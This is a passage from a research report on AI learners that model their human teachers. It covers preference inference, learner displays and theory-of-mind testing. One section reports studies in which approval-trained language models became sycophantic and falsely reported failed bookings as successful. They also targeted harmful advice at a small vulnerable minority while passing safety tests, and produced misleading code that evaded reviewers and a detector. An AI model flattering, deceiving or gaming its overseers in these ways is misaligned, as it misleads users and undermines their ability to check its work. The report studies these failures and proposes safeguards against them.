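A literal learner attributes both ratings to hovering, values hovering at their average of 4, and learns nothing about grasping. A learner that knows what she believed attributes each rating to that belief. If g is the value of grasping to her and h the value of hovering, then 0.8g + 0.2h = 8 and h = 0, so g = 10. The learner finds out that she wants the ball grasped, although it has never grasped the ball. The first clip alone would not have been enough, because g = 0 and h = 40 would also explain a rating of 8.

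A behaviour's value to the teacher is the sum of the values of its features, each weighted by how strongly it is present. Her rating is the same sum, but with the features she believes are present. Lang and Forré prove that her ratings determine the value of any behaviour whose true features are a weighted sum of the features she believed she saw in the clips she rated.

The learner can still work out what the teacher values when she misses many problems, provided she sometimes notices each kind. Suppose she gives a working program a 5 without noticing that it has a security flaw. If she never notices such flaws, her ratings are equally consistent with a flaw being worth −10 or +10. But if she spots a flaw in another working program and gives it −5, the flaw must be worth −10. The learner can then correct the first rating to −5, as long as it can detect the flaw on its own.

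Prior knowledge can replace some of the ratings. In another example, a hand has to press a button on a two-by-two grid, and the teacher watches from below, so she can't tell the top row from the bottom. A reward for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in her ratings, so the learner could not rule them out unless it knew that she values an arrangement and its mirror image equally.

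### When an inexact belief model is enough

These calculations require the learner to know exactly what the teacher believes, which is unrealistic. Lang and Forré prove that a different model will also work if it meets two conditions:

1. Whatever the teacher's values are, the model can reproduce both her ratings and the true value to her of every behaviour.
2. Any values in the model that reproduce her ratings also agree on the value of every behaviour.

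The model meets the first condition if a single linear map converts its features into the teacher's, both for what happened and for what she believes happened. It can therefore contain thousands of features she has never thought of. But this makes the second condition harder to meet, because such a model leaves at least as much undetermined as the true model does. The learner may therefore need more varied ratings.

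These conditions allow a model to describe the teacher's beliefs in different terms, but not to get them even slightly wrong. In the first clip of the hand, suppose the learner's model has her giving grasping a 50% chance when she really gave it 80%. The learner then infers that grasping is worth 16 points to her, when it is worth only 10. It still prefers grasping to hovering, but it would lose 12 points to achieve a grasp. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate models to future work.

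They suggest building the belief model from a large AI model, whose internal activity would supply the features. This would take three steps:

1. Run the model on what the teacher saw, adjusted so that it misses what she would miss.
2. Give each internal feature a weight, so that the weighted sum reproduces her ratings.
3. Run the unadjusted model on the full record of what happened, and apply the same weights.

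The adjustment is the least certain part. If her view lacks some information, giving the model the same view is enough. If she sees everything but lacks the skill to judge it, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier and less capable version of it. But other researchers have found that a model's internal activity can reveal the truth even when its answers are false. A model that imitates a person who misses a flaw may still represent the flaw internally, and the learner would wrongly conclude that she had seen it and approved. Lang and Forré's paper is theoretical, and they have not tested the proposal in an experiment.

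### Showing the teacher what the learner knows

A simpler remedy is to show the teacher the learner's state, as the question sorter's interface did by displaying its predictions. The learner then doesn't have to estimate what the teacher believes. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) compared people who taught a robot with no feedback, with a display of its progress, or with the display and rules to follow. The display clearly reduced the number of demonstrations people needed before the robot had covered 90% of a test grid.

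The learner can also show its state through its behaviour. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) had a learner indicate its best guess at the correct next action. The learner was a virtual character in one study and a physical robot that used its gaze in another. Such feedback could improve both the teaching and people's understanding of what the robot could do, whereas Richter and colleagues' score improved only the teaching. The gaze has to reflect what the robot has learned, because people also adapt to scripted gaze that means nothing.

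A display takes some of the teacher's attention, particularly if she is guiding a robot's arm by hand and has to look away to read a screen. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) compares three ways to tell her how uncertain the robot is: a percentage on a monitor, a display on the table that she reads by touch, and the same kind of display wrapped around the robot's arm. The researchers left the first or last part of a task out of the robot's training, so that a teacher who understood the signal would know which part to repeat. A follow-up, *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), measures how much her second demonstration reduces the robot's uncertainty.

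The remedies differ in what they cost:

| Remedy | Computation | Teacher's attention |
|---|---|---|
| Address the false belief | Another set of beliefs to update for every candidate teacher | One or two sentences after each card |
| Reinterpret her feedback | A large model run on what she saw, and again on what happened | None beyond her ratings, though these must be varied |
| Show the learner's state | Little, if the learner already calculates it | Reading the display and working out what to teach next |

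In the card game, the extra computation is small. With 24 rules and ten candidate teachers, the learner must compute at least 240 more probabilities. That number grows as the task gets larger and as the learner models more biases, and Callaghan and colleagues say they must reduce the computation before the method can handle more complex tasks.

A display can take up the teacher's attention but also reduce her work. Dallas and colleagues found that people understood the learning process better when robots made several stages of it visible, but these robots also required more work from them, such as labelling data or answering questions. In one study they reviewed, however, people who got feedback along the way repeated themselves less and reported a lower mental workload than those who had to give all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything.

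Callaghan and colleagues did not compare their learner with a full display of its beliefs, since their controls also revealed only one or two beliefs at a time. With only 24 rules, a simple chart might have worked just as well. A teacher who could see that three colour rules remained would have had a good reason to choose a green card. A second-order model is likely to be more useful when the learner has too many beliefs to fit on a screen, because the learner can use the model to select the beliefs that the teacher has misjudged.

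The people who rated the robot hand were wrong about what it had done, so showing them the learner's state would not have helped. A second camera would have solved that problem more simply than a model of their beliefs. Neither a camera nor a display helps a teacher who can see an entire mathematical proof but can't judge whether it is correct. Reinterpreting her feedback might still work, but her beliefs are also hardest for the learner to infer in this case.

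## Preventing the learner from exploiting its teacher model

A learner that can predict its teacher's reactions can use the predictions to infer what she wants from how she reacts, as the learners in the previous sections do, or to find whatever will please her. If training rewards the learner for her approval, pleasing her is the more direct way to earn reward, and a better teacher model makes it even easier.

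Most of the evidence on this problem comes from assistants built on language models. Users teach these assistants, often without thinking of it as teaching, when their ratings are used in training or when the assistant stores what they say and uses it later.

### When approval is the reward

The harm builds up in four steps:

1. The learner predicts how likely the teacher is to approve each answer it could give.
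2. Training makes the answers she approves more common.
3. Where she can't judge an answer, or doesn't check it, a bad answer may have the best chance of approval, and training favours that one too.
4. Her approval goes on record as evidence of what she wants, so the next round of training starts from the mistake.

Suppose a teacher asks which of two faults, A or B, is crashing her program. The evidence gives A a 70% chance and B a 30% chance, but she has a hunch that it's B. She checks a quarter of the answers she gets, and approves those only if they are right. Otherwise she goes by her hunch, approving B 80% of the time and A 20% of the time. If c is the share of answers she checks,

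chance of approval = c · P(answer is right) + (1 − c) · P(she approves it unchecked).

| Answer | Chance that it is right | Chance that she approves |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 32.5% |
| B | 30% | 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 67.5% |

A learner that maximises approval says B. She would have to check more than 60% of its answers before A became the better choice.

The learner can use its model of the teacher to win approval in three harmful ways. It can give the answer that fits the teacher's hunch, which is sycophancy. It can make its mistakes harder to find, so that she still has a false view of the work after checking it. Or it can change what she wants, or how she judges, to match what it has to offer. In the first two cases, she may still discover the problem by comparing the result with what she wanted, but the third also changes the standard she would use for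 that comparison.

### Early evidence from models trained on feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model already had safety training, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even extreme views. When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it learned to report that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it instead questioned whether the user should make the trip.

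In another test, only some users gave good ratings to answers that encouraged them to harm themselves or others. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to give them such answers and to behave properly with everyone else. Without being given an explicit teacher model, it picked up cues from the users' descriptions of themselves, even when those descriptions did not call anyone gullible. The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

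Another language model supplied the ratings, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their settings is unrealistic. They argue that this matters less given the 2% result, since a small minority of real users with such habits would be enough.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually with a program that imitates their ratings. The researchers asked 35 people to judge answers about a long text, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. Correct judgements earned more money. Training made people approve more answers, though the share of correct answers hardly changed:

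| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved, before training | Wrong answers approved, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The student judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, so they weren't putting in less effort. But the trained model's faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few tests the students thought to write.

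This model didn't know who would judge its answers, so it could exploit only weaknesses that many people share. Williams and colleagues point out that this usually protects paid raters. A learner that models one particular teacher could also exploit weaknesses specific to that teacher.

### Agreement fitted to a particular person

Later studies measure how an assistant's answers change when it knows something about its user. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of conversations from 38 US students. They asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts in which an online forum had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that this person was even partly at fault.

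Adding a profile distilled from a student's conversations raised the rate of sycophancy by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for the other two models. Conversations with no personal details also raised the rate for three of the five models, by 5 to 15 points, so not all of the effect comes from personal details.

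How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference to this kind of flattery. But when a model could describe a student's political views accurately, its explanations of policy moved closer to those views. A learner can therefore flatter its teacher without knowing her well, but it needs a fairly good model of her to slant its explanations toward her political views.

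*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages that invited undeserved agreement. Giving the models a one-paragraph profile of the user raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average, while someone else's profile barely changed it. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages whose writers seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of those whose writers seemed open to it.

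These tests used finished models, so they don't show that the models learned this behavior from people's approval. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for an incentive to agree in three collections of human ratings and found a weak one. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The differences were larger for some kinds of claim. When a user made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points among visitors to an open website who voted for the better of two answers, but −2.3 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values. The incentive seems to depend heavily on who gives the ratings and what the developer asks them to judge.

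It also appears in everyday use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automatic classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential to distort beliefs, the most common severe kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained on these ratings alone would therefore reward conversations that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions.

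### What people come to want

Flattery can also change what people look for. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model 6 to 9% more than other participants trusted a non-sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. By the end of one study, which lasted three weeks, users were nearly as likely to take personal problems to a sycophantic assistant as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

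Given a choice of response styles, most people preferred the sycophantic one. It made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better. A learner that models its teacher well should also make her feel understood, so she can't tell from that feeling whether the learner is using its model to serve her or to please her.

Neither study involved people who were deliberately training a machine. But if an assistant shifts its users' tastes towards flattery, they will reward more of it in their later ratings, and those ratings will look like a sincere record of what they want.

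### Help or manipulation?

A learner can also influence its teacher for her benefit. In the card game from the previous section, people taught a second-order learner more informatively, though many couldn't tell it apart from the other learners. Callaghan and colleagues write that people "aren't necessarily aware it's happening", and describe some of the learner's statements as a "nudge". Hidden influence on someone's behaviour is close to what many people mean by manipulation.

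Sharma and colleagues offer a more useful test, in which an assistant disempowers someone to the extent that it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. The learner in the card game did none of these things to its teacher. It told her what it was still unsure about, which made her picture of it more accurate. This also served her own goal, since her bonus depended on recognising when the learner knew the rule. She chose every card herself.

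Small changes would let the learner use the same ability to manipulate its teacher. Suppose its reward came from her rating at the end of the session. If its model showed that she was tired and nearly convinced, the learner could say "I know the Class is Color" when it was still unsure. She would finish early, feel that she had taught well and probably rate the learner highly. The statement would look like any other in the game, so she would have no way to tell that it was false.

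Whether the teacher notices each instance of influence therefore matters less than whose goal the influence serves and whether it leaves her with true beliefs. Disclosure still matters because it lets her check both. A designer could tell teachers beforehand that the learner picks its statements to correct their apparent misunderstandings, and see whether they still teach better. The improvement should persist if it comes from the information in those statements, so its disappearance would mean the learner was relying on teachers not knowing how it chose them. Callaghan and colleagues did not run this comparison.

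Sharma and colleagues accept that people sometimes choose to defer to others, and worry most about cases without informed consent or safeguards. But a teacher's consent to let the learner guide her choice of examples does not extend to letting it change what she wants taught.

### The same incentive without a teacher model

Building a literal learner, with no explicit model of its teacher's beliefs or habits, does not remove the incentive to exploit its teacher. The model that singled out 2% of its users had no explicit teacher model, and neither did the one that produced persuasive wrong answers.

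A learner of this kind is also harder to inspect. Wen and colleagues tried to detect their model's wrong programs from its internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs. By contrast, a designer can remove a written profile and compare the learner's answers with and without it to measure how much the profile contributes to flattery, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did.

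This is a good argument that leaving out the teacher model doesn't remove the danger, but it doesn't show that adding one is safe. The profiles in these experiments were in plain language that anyone could read, and they still made most models more sycophantic. A network may also infer things about the teacher that never appear in the profile. Changing what the learner is rewarded for is the more direct remedy, with or without a teacher model.

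### Interpreting approval instead of seeking it

The learner can use the same teacher model that makes flattery possible to recognize that the teacher's approval is sometimes weak evidence of being right. In the example of the crashing program, suppose the learner says A and the teacher rejects it. She would do that 60% of the time if A were right and 85% if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, the learner's belief in A should fall only from 70% to 62%. It should still say A, and perhaps suggest a test that would determine whether A is right.

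A learner whose reward is its own estimate of the answer's quality also gains nothing, on average, by seeking the teacher's approval. If it answers B, her approval should raise its belief that B is correct from 30% to 38%, and her disapproval should lower it to 14%. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely each reaction is, is still 30%. This holds only if the teacher model is accurate. A learner that wrongly assumed she checked everything would treat her approval as proof that B is correct.

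Klissarov and colleagues separate the two uses in practice. An automatic check decides their student's reward, so agreeing with the teacher is not rewarded in itself. They chose tasks with checkable answers partly to avoid subjective scoring, but still consider flattery a possible risk. Lang and Forré's method of reinterpreting ratings follows the same principle but is untested. The argument for this safeguard is strong, but nobody seems to have used human teachers to compare the same learner under both kinds of reward.

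### Letting the teacher see and correct the model

If the teacher can read what the learner believes about her, she can correct it. The best evidence that corrections work comes from *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026), which studied systems that extract short notes from past conversations for later use. In simulated conversations, a user defended a mistaken view. The researchers later asked the assistant a related question and counted how often it switched from the right answer to the one the user's mistake implied.

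On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched its answer 5.7% of the time when it could see the whole earlier conversation, but 41.2% of the time when it had only notes from the Mem0 system. The notes kept the user's opinion but often left out the assistant's objections. When the user had explicitly admitted the mistake after an objection, the rate with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

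That requires a teacher who realises she was wrong. Bensal and colleagues also tried changes that don't depend on her:

| Version of the notes | Switched to the user's mistake (moral questions) | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that they may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Including the assistant's side of the conversation | 20.3% | 75.2% |
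| Replaced by a summary of both sides | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The third version often recorded the assistant's objection as the user's belief. A teacher who read that record would find a muddled account of her own views, so a model that teachers can inspect should record who said what.

The teacher should also see the stored record itself, since asking the learner about it may not be enough. An assistant may agree that it remembers something it never stored, so *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, includes questions based on false memories.

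Conversation could still help the teacher understand the record. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models actively help people understand them, whereas researchers usually examine a model's internal workings. In agentic interpretability, the model works out what a person knows and misunderstands and uses this to decide what to explain next, and the person comes to understand the model better. A teacher could use such a conversation to find out how the learner has interpreted her instructions, even if she didn't know what to ask.

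A model that tailors its explanations to someone can also tailor them to mislead her. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss important behaviour in a deceptive model, and think direct inspection may suit high-stakes uses better. Even a cooperative model may explain its own behaviour wrongly. They suggest testing whether the person can predict what the model will do with new examples, which is much harder to fake than a satisfying explanation. Researchers could also, they suggest, alter a model's internal workings while questioning it, and look for contradictions between its answers and what they observe. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments.

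### Outcomes the teacher did not judge

Running the program would show whether fault A or fault B was causing the crash, whatever the teacher believed. The most direct evidence for any of the safeguards comes from Wen and colleagues, who rewarded their models for correctness instead of likely approval. The models got better at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

Using another AI model's approval in place of the teacher's is less reliable. Williams and colleagues had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the first model from lying about failed bookings. The first model then learned to talk users out of booking, which the second model often failed to recognise as harmful. Adding standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour but made the model look safer on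 tests.

An AI judge can also introduce its own bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules for 20 values such as "supportiveness" and "social harmony". The rule for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting the user even when she was wrong. Models trained on these rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained on rules that favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

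Many things people teach, such as which tone they like in a letter, have no independent test. A designer could ask for a second rating later, once the teacher has seen the consequences. Sharma and colleagues found that some users regretted sending messages Claude had written for them. But most users who acted on false beliefs Claude had encouraged kept believing them. Later ratings would therefore catch some bad advice, but probably not a successful deception.

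### Keeping less about the teacher

Storing less about the teacher gives the learner less to exploit and protects more of her privacy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving out the user's profile when a task calls for factual correction. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when assistants should disregard their memories, supports this. Its questions had objective answers and put no pressure on the models to agree, but models still repeated biases from the user's stored memories.

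Reducing the amount of data is not enough. On the moral questions in Bensal and colleagues' study, Mem0 supplied an average of only 1.3 notes, or about 47 tokens (short pieces of text), yet produced the most sycophancy of the three systems tested. Deleting sensitive facts may not be enough either. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the political views of 71% of the students in Jain and colleagues' study at least somewhat accurately from two weeks of ordinary queries.

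People may also object to the data collection itself. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, asked 26 industry practitioners to design products that recognise passing mental states such as frustration or hesitation. They review earlier research in which some people called such service robots "creepy" and didn't want to trade personal information for friendlier treatment. People also disliked cameras in their homes, even when assured that the cameras only detected presence and stored no images. A learner that watched its teacher's face to tell satisfaction from fatigue would probably meet the same resistance.

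A designer could therefore keep only what helps the learner interpret the teaching, such as how often the teacher comments on mistakes, and discard her opinions and personal history. That would protect her privacy and remove much of what the learner could use to flatter her. But the learner could use a record of what she overlooks to predict which mistakes she will let pass, so even this small teacher model is open to misuse if her approval is still the reward.

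## Testing a learner's model of its teacher

To judge whether a learner's model of its teacher is useful, a designer needs to know whether the model predicts what the teacher will do, whether the learner uses it to infer the right lesson, and whether teaching goes better as a result. The teacher's approval is not enough to judge this. A system can do well on one of the three criteria and badly on another.

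Suppose the teacher of the question sorter from the start of this report skips four out of five questions late in a session. If the sorter learns this pattern and predicts a skip for every late question, it is right 80% of the time. It also treats each skip as a sign that its top guess was correct, and adds that guess to its training data. But she is skipping because she is tired, and only 60 of its guesses on 100 skipped questions are correct. The sorter therefore adds 40 wrong labels to its training data, even though it predicts her skips well.

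Now suppose the learner avoids this mistake by first watching how she handles 36 questions whose answers it already knows. At 50 seconds each, that takes half an hour, which she could have spent labelling 36 difficult questions. The learner may then interpret her skips correctly but still end up with a worse classifier than a literal learner that used the half-hour for labels.

### Story tests and their critics

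Most theory-of-mind tests for language models use short stories. In the classic one, Sally puts an object away and leaves, Anne moves it, and the model must say where Sally will look. Some researchers took high scores as a sign that theory of mind had emerged from language training. Others soon disputed this. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), their criticisms led to a second generation of tests with more balanced questions that models could not have seen in training.

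Improving the questions doesn't address the objection that answering questions about someone differs from dealing with them. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, the ability to predict others, from "functional" theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them. (This sense of "literal" is unrelated to literal learners.) They had language models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned a point and a loss lost one, so a player choosing at random would average one point less per round than a perfect player.

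| | Opponent's moves predicted | Shortfall per round | Shortfall if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Simple program that keeps a table of results | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted what was coming but made little use of its predictions when it played. These models are several generations old, so the result shows only that such a gap between prediction and play can exist.

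Juneja and colleagues looked for the gap between answering questions about a partner's knowledge and acting on that knowledge in seven newer models, including GPT-5.4. The models controlled agents in a simulated house, where each agent knew different things and could send only a few messages. On the harder half of the tasks, no model completed any task in all three of its attempts, though on average they correctly answered 45% of questions about what their partners knew. These results overstate the contrast, because success in all three attempts is a stricter standard than an average, and the program that wrote the harder tasks worked mainly from examples that earlier models had failed. On the standard half, a Gemini Pro model completed 39% of its attempts but answered only 28% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o3 completed 13% and answered 34%. Since a model can score higher on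 either measure, a designer can't use one score as a substitute for the other.

### Do better story scores help people?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (May 2026), Gong, Chen and colleagues tested whether methods that raise a model's scores on story questions also make it more useful. They tried four methods on two older models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. For two of the methods, they prompted the model either to anticipate what the user might need next or to take the user's perspective. For the other two, they trained the model on story questions, either by imitating correct answers or by reinforcement learning, which they used only with Llama.

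The models then worked with simulated users on nine tasks. Seven had a measurable goal, such as solving maths problems, writing code or editing a document. The other two were counselling and emotional support. The researchers also recruited 100 people online and assigned half to each model family. Each person chose one of six problems, such as a job crisis or poor sleep, and discussed it for three rounds. In every round they ranked unlabelled replies from all versions of the model, and the conversation continued from their favourite.

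The results for GPT-4o were:

| | Unmodified | Anticipation prompt | Perspective prompt | Trained on stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions (Hi-ToM) | 49.0% | 50.7% | 51.3% | 52.0% |
| Maths, physics and moral questions | 83.2% | 83.4% | 82.6% | 83.3% |
| Counselling score | 7.37 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.40 |
| People's average ranking (1 is best) | 2.53 | 2.48 | 2.43 | 2.56 |

No method significantly improved either model on the tasks with a measurable goal, and Llama trained to imitate story answers did significantly worse at physics. The prompts improved GPT-4o's counselling scores, but people showed no significant preference for any version (p = 0.52 for GPT-4o and 0.94 for Llama). Each group had 50 people. Gong and colleagues had calculated that 37 in the GPT-4o group and 30 in the Llama group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting even weak agreement about which version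 was best.

The GPT-4o results are a weak test of the idea because the model's story scores rose by only two or three points, leaving little improvement to carry over. The Llama results are stronger evidence because reinforcement learning raised the score on another story test from 61% to 81%. The trained model still did no better on the maths, physics and moral questions, and people ranked its replies first 11% of the time, compared with 19% for the unmodified model.

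The ranking test also measures a preference that people share. Some participants wanted sympathy before advice and others wanted a short list of things to do, so a version could suit some people very well without winning overall. Several complained about advice they had already tried, which a model that kept track of what they knew might have avoided. Since nobody was teaching, the study doesn't show whether any of these methods would help a model learn from a person.

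### What the tests are supposed to measure

Testing is difficult partly because researchers use "theory of mind" to mean different things. Yin and colleagues cite a test on which GPT-4 scored about 90% on questions about mental states, 50% on predicting behaviour and 15% on judging it. Someone could quote any of these figures as its theory-of-mind score. Yin and colleagues argue that researchers should stop testing the machine alone and study how a person and a machine change each other's behaviour while working together. In one study they cite, the machine's theory of mind made no significant difference to a team's performance, but the person's understanding of the machine did. Two-way communication sometimes made performance worse, and people reported a heavier workload.

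The disagreement continued into 2026. In *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on theory of mind, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) write that scientists and engineers still disagree widely about what theory of mind is. The psychologist Geoff Bird, a keynote speaker at the workshop, called for researchers to abandon inadequate tests.

Cuzzolin tries to settle the matter with a formal definition. A machine theory of mind is a process f that takes an agent, or a class of agents, and produces a model m. The model takes a situation and produces "insights" about the agent, such as an intention or a likely next action:

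f: agent → m,  m: situation → insights.

The process must keep revising its models as evidence comes in. For the question sorter, f would turn a teacher's record into a teacher model. Given the question on the screen, m would predict whether the teacher will skip it or estimate which category she wants.

The definition separates having a good m for one teacher from having an f that works for other teachers, two abilities that a test could easily confuse. A designer may spend months perfecting the first without achieving the second, so the test needs teachers whose data was not used to build the system. The definition covers only the insights, so a learner could satisfy it without improving anyone's teaching. The designer still has to measure directly whether teaching improves.

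### Crossing teachers with learners

If a learner with a teacher model does better than one without, the model may not be the reason. The learner may have had more data or, as in the simulated kitchen, a better teacher. Pairing each kind of teacher with each kind of learner, as in the bandit study, separates the learner's effect from the teacher's. In the earlier notation, the quantity to calculate from such a design is

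[U(T₁, L₁) − U(T₁, L₀)] − [U(T₀, L₁) − U(T₀, L₀)].

This is the teacher-aware learner's advantage with a pedagogic teacher minus its advantage with a literal one. A learner that is simply better would have the same advantage with both, so the difference would be zero. In the lawn example, the difference is 0.5 − (−0.25) = 0.75. Researchers can't make a person into one kind of teacher, but they can ask some people to do a task and others to demonstrate it, then check whether the two groups behaved differently.

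### Wrong and exchanged profiles

*Teaching the Harness* (Liu and Wu, 2026), in which the teacher models the student, provides the best example of two other controls. One language model, Claude Sonnet 5, taught another, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to do small computing jobs such as renaming files and restocking an inventory. The student had at most ten steps for each job. The teacher couldn't retrain the student, but could write short procedures for it to read beforehand. A procedure entered the library only if it raised the student's success rate on practice tasks.

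One version of the teacher worked from records of the student's failed attempts. The other also kept a profile of what the student got wrong and why, and tested its explanations with specially made tasks. In a run with a smaller student, Qwen3-8B, and a different teacher, one of these tests showed that the student could restock two items but failed with five or more. The teacher concluded that the student was running out of steps and told it to look up all the stock levels at once. The student then succeeded at 92% of inventory tasks, compared with 8% without teaching. The teacher without a profile told the student to check items one by one, and the student never succeeded.

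Across four runs with the main pair, the student succeeded at 75.0% of tasks untaught, 81.0% with the ordinary teacher and 86.5% with the teacher that kept a profile. To test whether the profile's content mattered, Liu and Wu replaced it with one of two false profiles. One described the student as a leading model that hardly needed to worry about step limits, and the other described it as a tiny model that needed help with everything. The teachers given false profiles wrote 48 procedures, none of which passed the practice test, while the ordinary teacher's four runs ended with 13 learned procedures in use. The student's success rate was 75.0% with the flattering profile and 79.2% with the unflattering one, about the same as without teaching.

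A false profile therefore removed the benefit but did little further harm, probably because the practice test kept bad procedures out. A learner that misreads a person's corrections may have no such test. The false profiles were also extreme, and the teacher could not revise them. In practice, a profile is more likely to be slightly wrong, and the study doesn't show what effect that would have.

Exchanging profiles is a subtler test, because each profile is accurate for somebody. Liu and Wu exchanged the finished libraries of two students that had the same teacher:

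| Student | No library | Other student's library | Own library |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 83.3% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

Each student has to be tested with both libraries, because if one library were simply better, both students would do better with it. Each did better with its own, which suggests that the lessons suited the student they were written for. The evidence is firmer for DeepSeek, whose 10-point difference has a 95% interval of 2.5 to 18.3, than for Gemini, whose 3.3-point difference has an interval that starts at zero.

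These success rates are also noisy. All four false-profile runs ended with the same six starter procedures, yet their final success rates ranged from 71.7% to 82.5%. This makes some of the study's smaller differences hard to interpret. For instance, without the specially made tasks, the teacher predicted the student's results just as well, but the student's success rate was four points lower. That drop could be due to worse teaching or to chance.

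A clearer case is GPT-5.4 Mini, a stronger student. Prediction was scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for always answering 50%. Over three runs, the teacher with a profile predicted better, averaging 0.057 against the ordinary teacher's 0.093, but the student's success rate was identical with either teacher in every run. The student already succeeded at 89% of tasks untaught, so a teacher that knew it better had little room to raise that rate.

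### Equal feedback

In the main comparison, the teacher with a profile got results from extra tasks and read more than twice as much text as the ordinary teacher. Some of its 5.4-point advantage may therefore come from having more evidence, and the other controls don't rule this out. Liu and Wu propose replaying the same evidence to both teachers.

When comparing learners taught by a human, the designer must first decide what to hold equal between them. Giving each learner the same number of answers favours the one that asks harder questions. It is usually fairer to give each the same amount of the teacher's time, including any time she spends on calibration, because time is what she gives up. Learners that talk also need to talk equally often, which is why the card-game study had one control for the timing of statements and another for their content.

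### What simulated users can show

Simulated teachers are cheap to use, and the designer knows each one's goal, which makes it easy to check whether the learner has inferred it. But the results can depend on whether the teacher is simulated or human.

*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* gave different traits to language models playing users in 23,400 simulated conversations and measured the share of their messages that treated the assistant as having a mind, for instance by asking "What do you think?" The share ranged from 17.8% to 52.9% depending on which model played the user, but only from 32.2% to 35.4% depending on which model played the assistant. Describing the user as anxious about close relationships raised the share by 24 percentage points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user and by 1.6 points when GPT-6.1 Sol did. None of the 13 traits had a significant effect with all four user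 models.

Neutral descriptions of similar length changed almost nothing, so the effects were not due to longer prompts. But describing the user as experienced with AI raised the share nearly as much as describing them as inexperienced, which contradicts earlier research on people. The models may have been acting out whatever subject the description raised. The paper also cites a study that ran the same kind of experiment with simulated users and with people. The AI's characteristics mattered much more to the people. A simulated trial could therefore underestimate the effect of changing the learner, which is what a designer wants to measure.

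Simulated teachers are useful for finding faults, checking that the learner can recover a goal the designer has chosen, and deciding which ideas are worth testing on people. Designers should use several models as teachers and report the results for each separately. Designers can't learn from simulations how common a teaching habit is among people, when people get tired, or how much time the learner's model of its teacher would save them.

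### A test plan for the question sorter

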